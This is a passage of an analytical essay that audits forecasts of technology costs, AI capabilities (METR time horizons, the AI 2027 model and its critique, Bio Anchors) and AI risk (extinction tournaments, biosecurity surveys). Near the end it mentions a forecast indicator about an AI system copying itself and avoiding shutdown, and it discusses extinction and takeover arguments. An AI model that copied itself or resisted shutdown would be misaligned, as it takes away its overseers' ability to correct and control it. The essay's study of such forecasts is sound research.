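The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Researchers chose them mainly because the data were available, and a technology that nobody adopted rarely leaves a long price record. About 80% of the 66 passed the test for improvement. Way and colleagues, who include Farmer, write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. They give the example of carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

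The 53 technologies are also less varied than they might seem, because 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Many of those series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of the raw materials for many chemicals. US milk, with 79 years of prices, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight didn't change the results much.

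### Extrapolation as a default

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay mainly about AI trend lines, defends extrapolation for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Every exponential eventually flattens, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. The essay recommends Lindy's law, under which a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, a trend that has lasted $a$ years has a chance of $t/(a+t)$ of ending within the next $t$ years. For the 33-year fall in solar prices up to 2013, the chance of the trend ending by 2023 would be 10/43, or 23%.

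The rule assumes that the observer sees the trend at a random point in its life. Its answer also depends on the starting date chosen for the trend. A forecaster who dated solar's trend from 1958, when a satellite first used solar panels, would put the chance of a break by 2023 at 15%.

The essay's example of a broken trend is the airspeed record. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each took over as the previous technology reached its limit, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. Gambhir (2021) lists similar obstacles to further falls in energy costs, including material shortages, efficiency limits and possibly slower learning as a technology matures.

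These limits are real, but forecasters have been poor at predicting when they will apply. Many climate-policy models include a floor below which the cost of solar can't fall, and Way and colleagues show that actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. They know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out of their own model. The climate-policy models also limit how fast solar can spread, which makes its prospects look worse, and so far those limits have been much too strict.

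Nuclear power is the hardest case for extrapolating from growth alone. Way and colleagues note that solar, wind and batteries have spread at a rate similar to nuclear power's in the 1970s, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a 1980 forecast based on nuclear output would have been far too optimistic. But solar's costs fell as it grew, while nuclear's did not. US experts underestimated nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades, so a simple trend line might have beaten them on costs too, by being more pessimistic.

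## Forecasts of AI capability

No organisation has forecast AI progress for as long as the International Energy Agency has projected solar power. The closest equivalents to an institutional forecaster are surveys of experts, and few of their questions have resolved. Most public forecasts extend a trend, usually the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that trend steepens, while in a forecast by a team at the Wharton business school it levels off. An older forecast, Bio Anchors, extended the growth of computing power.

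### Expert surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016, questions researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. The combined answer of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. Anyone claiming to beat this panel could compare their model with whichever answer turned out less accurate.

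The panel did fairly well on narrow milestones. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum scored forecasts from the 2016 round and gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The panel had expected nine milestones by then, and the scorer judged that ten had happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed several hundred specialists at regular intervals since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so its record of scored forecasts is short. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered in the next section, also included questions about AI progress.

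Another survey asked for forecasts for the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual top score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate AI.

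### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Length means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the successful times, using the geometric mean. Where no reliable time exists, an expert estimates one.
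2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

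The tasks used to measure a two-hour horizon are self-contained and have checkable answers, and the people timed on them came to them fresh, like a new contractor. A model with that horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours.

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can depend on very few tasks. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

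### Revisions to the task set

Auditors of AI capability forecasts have to ask which version of the measurements a forecast was meant to predict, as economists do with vintages of GDP. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger task set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| | Original task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
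| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend since 2023 steepened although no model had changed. Starting from five hours, two years of growth gives about 107 hours at the old rate and 239 at the new one. METR attributes the change mainly to the choice of tasks and thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time from 2019 onwards stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

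Statistical choices also affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. METR (2026) then tested what else could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, from its corrected value of 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to about seven hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success improved the model's results but cut the estimate to nine hours, because a few careless failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times.

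The original sets also ran out of hard tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on a longer and more open-ended set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

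Changes to METR's task set make it hard to score even a careful forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near her 80th percentile, which one outcome in five should reach or exceed. But that figure comes from a different task set than the one METR was using when she made the forecast.

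The horizon may also be a poor guide to work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the horizons Naam infers from general benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times both internal figures. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things. The gap still matters for anyone using the trend to predict when AI will automate research.

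### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario has AI systems automating coding and then AI research within 2027. Its supporting model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

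1. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, which first doubles in 4.5 months.
2. It gives roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. It finds the date when the horizon reaches the level that a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set this at ten years and the other, Nikola Jurkovic, at 1.5 months.
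4. It adds a few months for the system to become cheap, then shortens the whole path because AI would speed up AI research.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal took the model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The superexponential description implies a definite formula,

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

with $H_0$ the starting horizon, $T_0$ the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the 10% reduction. This reaches infinity when $t = T_0/\alpha$, here after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's median arrival date was still 2035.

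The formula also makes the forecast depend very little on the required horizon. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Crossing that gap takes 28 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but less than eight on the superexponential curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the 10% figure, which was a fixed value in the original model, with no uncertainty range.

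titotal's next objection was the fit to the past. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's own help. Jurkovic's stated guess was 3–30%. The curves also fitted METR's historical data poorly.

The code also differed from the write-up. The authors' preferred version of the model first forecasts when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up described fitting a curve to past scores, which gave a range of early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors had also widely shared a graph as the model's prediction, but it did not come from the model and left out METR's two earliest data points.

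### Two curves through the same points

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 80% horizons. One is the superexponential formula with its constants re-estimated ($H_0$ = 9.5 minutes, $T_0$ = 0.3855 years, $\alpha$ = 8.38%). The other is a gentler curve, $H_0 \times 2^{0.1t^2+2.17t}$. Each has three constants and both fit about equally well, but they soon part.

| Date (approximate) | Superexponential curve | Gentler curve |
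|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Early 2021 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Early 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Early 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Early 2026 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| Early 2027 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Early 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| Autumn 2029 | Infinite | About 900 hours |

The curves differ by a factor of 3.4 after two years and 25 after three. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem on the January 2026 task set, where four reasonable models fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

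A single early result can't settle which of two forecast curves is right. In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. In the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose published graph showed about four hours by the end of that year. The result did count against that graph, but the re-fitted superexponential curve gives 29 minutes for that month and the gentler curve gives 24. METR's margins of error are often a factor of two either way, so the result is only 1.07 times as likely under the gentler curve as under the superexponential one. Someone who began at even odds should move to 52:48 in favour of the gentler curve. By early 2027, if the margins stay the same, a single measurement that fell on one of the curves would favour that curve by about 450 to 1.

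### What the authors conceded

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project acknowledged several errors and paid titotal $500. The most important was a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research, which explained most of the model's poor fit to the past. Fixing it alone made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

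The authors disagreed that the model was bad. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but said they should have given the superexponential curve more weight, not less.

The main argument given for faster-than-exponential growth starts from METR's definition of task length as the time a person would need. An AI that is better than people at every task would succeed however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. titotal treats length as a measure of difficulty, on which an infinite horizon makes little sense. The argument is sound on METR's definition, but it only shows that growth becomes faster than exponential at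 some point. It gives no reason to expect this in 2025, or to expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, and the model's dates depend on both.

By August 2026 the group no longer relied on the measure alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method has "huge weaknesses", including the possibility that no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

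### Grading the dated predictions

*AI 2027* made many predictions for 2025 that were precise enough to grade numerically, which is rare among forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them by calculating how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75% based on preliminary data from July.

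The grade depends on choices made after the forecast. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but the authors explain why they think this is a worse measure. Actual progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model and 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained the error. The published graph is the right one to score because it is the forecast readers saw.

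A pace also doesn't show whether a simpler rule would have done better. METR's long-run doubling time in March 2025 was seven months, which implies growth of 3.3 times a year. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes gives a forecast of 49 minutes for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so this naive rule was much closer than the graph that had shown four hours a month or two earlier. At the 50% level, however, the same rule gives 3.3 hours and METR measured 12, so the faster growth that *AI 2027* assumed did better. An auditor could therefore make the naive rule look good or bad by choosing the success rate.

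### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from these figures that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

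They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtering is correct if the model is right and an unlikely future has arrived. But if the model gave that future a 4% chance because its structure is wrong, the filter keeps simulations from the model's least reliable region. They list possible reasons why the model was wrong.

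The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. At the low end of METR's range, where the overall speed-up is 1.3 times, AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

The group's forecasts have now moved in both directions.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
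| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave the April date. No outcome yet exists that could vindicate the original scenario, although the November post's title, which puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", reads like a vindication. A revision only records what the forecaster has learned. The forecast event has also changed, from writing code to doing research. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the model of April 2025 will look accurate, although the forecasters know that its median rested partly on a bug.

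### A curve that levelled off

METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. When an exponential has reached $E$, the matching S-curve with ceiling $L$ has reached $E/(1+E/L)$. When the exponential reaches five hours, S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100 hours are at 4.98 and 4.76 hours, too close for a test of a few hundred tasks to distinguish. If the exponential doubles every four months, two years later it reaches 320 hours, while the S-curves reach 242 and 76.

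*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), the Wharton team's paper, fitted an S-curve with three constants and put its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at that point. A 12-hour ceiling would therefore require the curve to have reached six hours by June 2025, when the longest horizon on METR's January task set was about two hours. The paper appeared on 4 February 2026, and within three weeks METR had measured a horizon of over 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

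The way the team measured errors made this likely. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. A 100% error on GPT-4's horizon of 3.6 minutes therefore adds 13 to the total, while a 10% error on Opus 4.5's 320 minutes adds about 1,000. As a result, a handful of models from 2025 determined the curve, and the earlier models that show the exponential trend had little effect on it.

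Astral Codex Ten ranks this paper first in a list of premature S-curves, ahead of the solar projections. The Opus 4.6 result alone was weaker evidence than that ranking suggests, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the lower end would have been compatible with a slowdown. Lindy's law, the essay's own default, didn't rule out a slowdown either, since it gives a 22% chance that a trend dating from 2019 would end within two years. METR has since measured longer horizons, which rule out a ceiling of a few hours.

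The paper's broader argument has held up better than its S-curve. The version of *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference, is a position paper arguing that the data don't support exponential growth. The team also said it wasn't clear that progress would plateau. The failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out others, including any with a ceiling too high to show in the data so far.

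### Bio Anchors in retrospect

In 2020 Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train and when developers could afford that much. She could not measure the requirement directly, so she averaged several guesses, or "anchors". One was based on the computation of a human brain, and another on the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected growth in spending and in computation per dollar, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

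Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to the Bio Anchors forecast with later data, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were fairly close. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 200% a year, compared with a forecast of 30%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made "effective compute", the product of all the inputs, grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

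Those rates imply that real compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, compared with about 2.8 in Bio Anchors. According to the review, the gap to be covered is about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, each correction shortens the wait as follows.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Real compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
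| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting that one input removes nine of the ten years. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was based on six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, since gains on a narrow, well-defined task might not carry over. Later research found that progress looks far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 model was an easy task. Using her source's figure unadjusted would have removed only about four years, so most of the error was already in the source.

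The choice of anchors mattered much less, although critics had focused mostly on it. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the result. Cotra tested how sensitive her results were, but she used single values for growth rates instead of ranges. Under the model, the probability of arrival as early as today's typical forecast was less than 10%.

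Scott Alexander's review treats the headline forecast as about twenty years too late, but nobody can measure that error yet, because the review compares the forecast with newer ones, including a recalculation by Crox that gives 2030. Alexander also wrote the story in *AI 2027*. Only the forecast's inputs have been checked against later data. The forecast dates have also kept moving earlier, with Cotra's own median at 2040 by 2022. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster could have moved further the first time. The energy agency's solar projections were also repeatedly revised in one direction.

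### Free choices and scored outcomes

| | Free choices | Data points | Scored since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model | About 9 constants, or 14 in the preferred version, plus the curve's shape | 11 AI models | One year of predictions on benchmarks, revenue and compute |
| Wharton curve | 3 constants, plus the curve's shape and how to measure errors | Between 11 and 33 AI models, depending on the version of METR's data | The horizons of later models, far above the curve |
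| Bio Anchors | Five anchors and their weights, plus three growth rates | Six image models for algorithmic efficiency | Three growth rates, two of them close |

Even the simpler version of the *AI 2027* model had nearly as many constants as data points, so enough tuning could have made it match METR's history closely, and such a match would have meant little. In fact it matched poorly, because its authors set most of the constants by judgement. That protects a model from one kind of overfitting, but it means the forecast mostly reflects their opinions. The Wharton curve had few constants and still failed, because the data could not determine the most important one, the ceiling.

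The scored outcomes also overlap, because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when the same few companies release better models. Twelve such measures with an average correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two independent ones, by the formula for overlapping countries in the IMF section. Many people publish trend lines for AI, and the one closest to the latest model gets the most attention. This is the same problem as picking the best of many trading rules.

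## Forecasts of AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely humanity was to suffer various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The two groups' median estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. An auditor can score most forecasts of AI capability within a few years, but not these forecasts of extinction. If AI kills everyone, no one will be alive to score them, and if it doesn't, the outcome will barely distinguish the two groups because both considered survival very likely.

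### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Institute called the exercise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The Institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a post written with the Institute.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
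|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the groups' forecasts, in percentage points, was larger for AI than for any other risk in the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Still, when the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

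Probabilities this small are also hard to elicit. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, since they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities, but the Institute had not tested this. Even a small part of this effect would exceed the eightfold gap between the groups.

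### Track record against domain knowledge

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which the AI experts as a group lack. Superforecasters also have less of a personal stake in the answer. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts dropped out far more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed could have had unusually strong views.

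The sceptics argue that extinction needs many things to go wrong in sequence, and that killing everyone is hard even for an AI that kills most people. They also distrust long chains of theory without real examples. If extinction requires five steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If each step has a 33% chance, it is about 0.4%. A moderate disagreement about each step is therefore enough to reproduce the whole gap between the groups.

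People who worry more reply that survival also requires many things to go right. Developers have to solve a hard technical problem while competing with one another, and the arrival of a more intelligent species has often ended badly for others, as it did for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. They think forecasters who start from the usual pace of change are using the wrong base rate.

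The superforecasters' record also covers mostly geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Hadshar notes little evidence that this skill extends to technical fields, long horizons or unprecedented events. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most, thought many of the others mistook recent AI progress for hype. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length. But McCluskey also didn't notice any experts with substantial expertise in machine learning, which weakens the argument for deferring to the experts. He also thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions.

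### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

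Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two naive forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

On the AI questions, by contrast, the outcomes surprised both groups, and they surprised the superforecasters more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

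| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard less than three years after the forecasts closed.

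The last column is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which each outcome should shift the odds towards the experts' view of AI progress. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they are treated as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which still favours the experts' view.

Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million. These were not the experts who forecast AI progress, but a tendency to expect fast progress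 in one's own field would explain both results. The AI experts' lead may therefore reflect that tendency as well as knowledge.

Short-term accuracy was not significantly correlated with estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it seems, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill poorly, and that noise pushes correlations towards zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones. When two people make similar short-term forecasts, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100.

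More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### AI and biological risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Institute also asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, and 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

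Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists were therefore off by more than five years on a question about their own field, and the generalists did no better.

A later forecast missed in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

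| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the true success rate with language models could be roughly 2% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was above that range. Their lead over the specialists was not statistically significant, as the survey included only 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

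Together, the two studies show that forecasters can underestimate how soon a model will reach a given score and still overestimate what people will be able to do with a model that reaches it. Only the second forecast bears directly on risk. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those the novices used.

### How many cases it would take

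The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that the world would reach 2100 without an AI extinction, and the experts gave 97%. If the world does survive, the likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027, so someone who began at even odds between the two forecasts would end at 50.7% for the superforecasters'. Scott Alexander argues in *The Extinction Tournament* that everyone taking part understood that survival would settle almost nothing.

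Telling the two figures apart therefore requires many cases. If the true rate is $p$ and the rival forecast is $q$, the average evidence from one case, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is

$$D = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about $\ln 20 / D \approx 3.0 / D$ independent cases. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, $D$ is 0.0187 and about 160 cases are needed. If the experts' 3% is right, $D$ is 0.0361 and about 83 are needed. The same formula gives the figures for the other disputed probabilities.

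| Forecasts to tell apart | Cases needed if the lower is right | Cases needed if the higher is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% or 3% | 160 | 83 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% or 12% | 45 | 26 |
| Human-caused epidemic in a given year, 0.3% or 1.5% | 410 | 250 |

For extinction, a case would be a separate world that developed AI under similar conditions. There is only one world, and counting countries separately doesn't help because they would all share the outcome. The epidemic forecasts repeat every year, but 250 years is too long to wait, and the risk would change in that time.

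The calculation also treats each figure as a known rate, like the chance of rolling a given number on a fair die. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with one side known to carry a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker who cares about stars needs both numbers. A single median such as 0.38% could mean either that AI is reliably quite safe or that there is a small chance that it is very dangerous.

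### Indicators agreed in advance

Nobody can score the final outcome, so researchers have looked for something to score sooner. The most direct method is to have both sides name in advance the events that would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%.

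The two sides and the organisers proposed about 250 indicators, most of which would resolve by 2030, and made forecasts on the best ones. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the worried group 25%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1% and the worried group's would be 25%. If it didn't, the medians would be 0.10% and 22.8%. Either way, the groups would stay more than 20 points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap.

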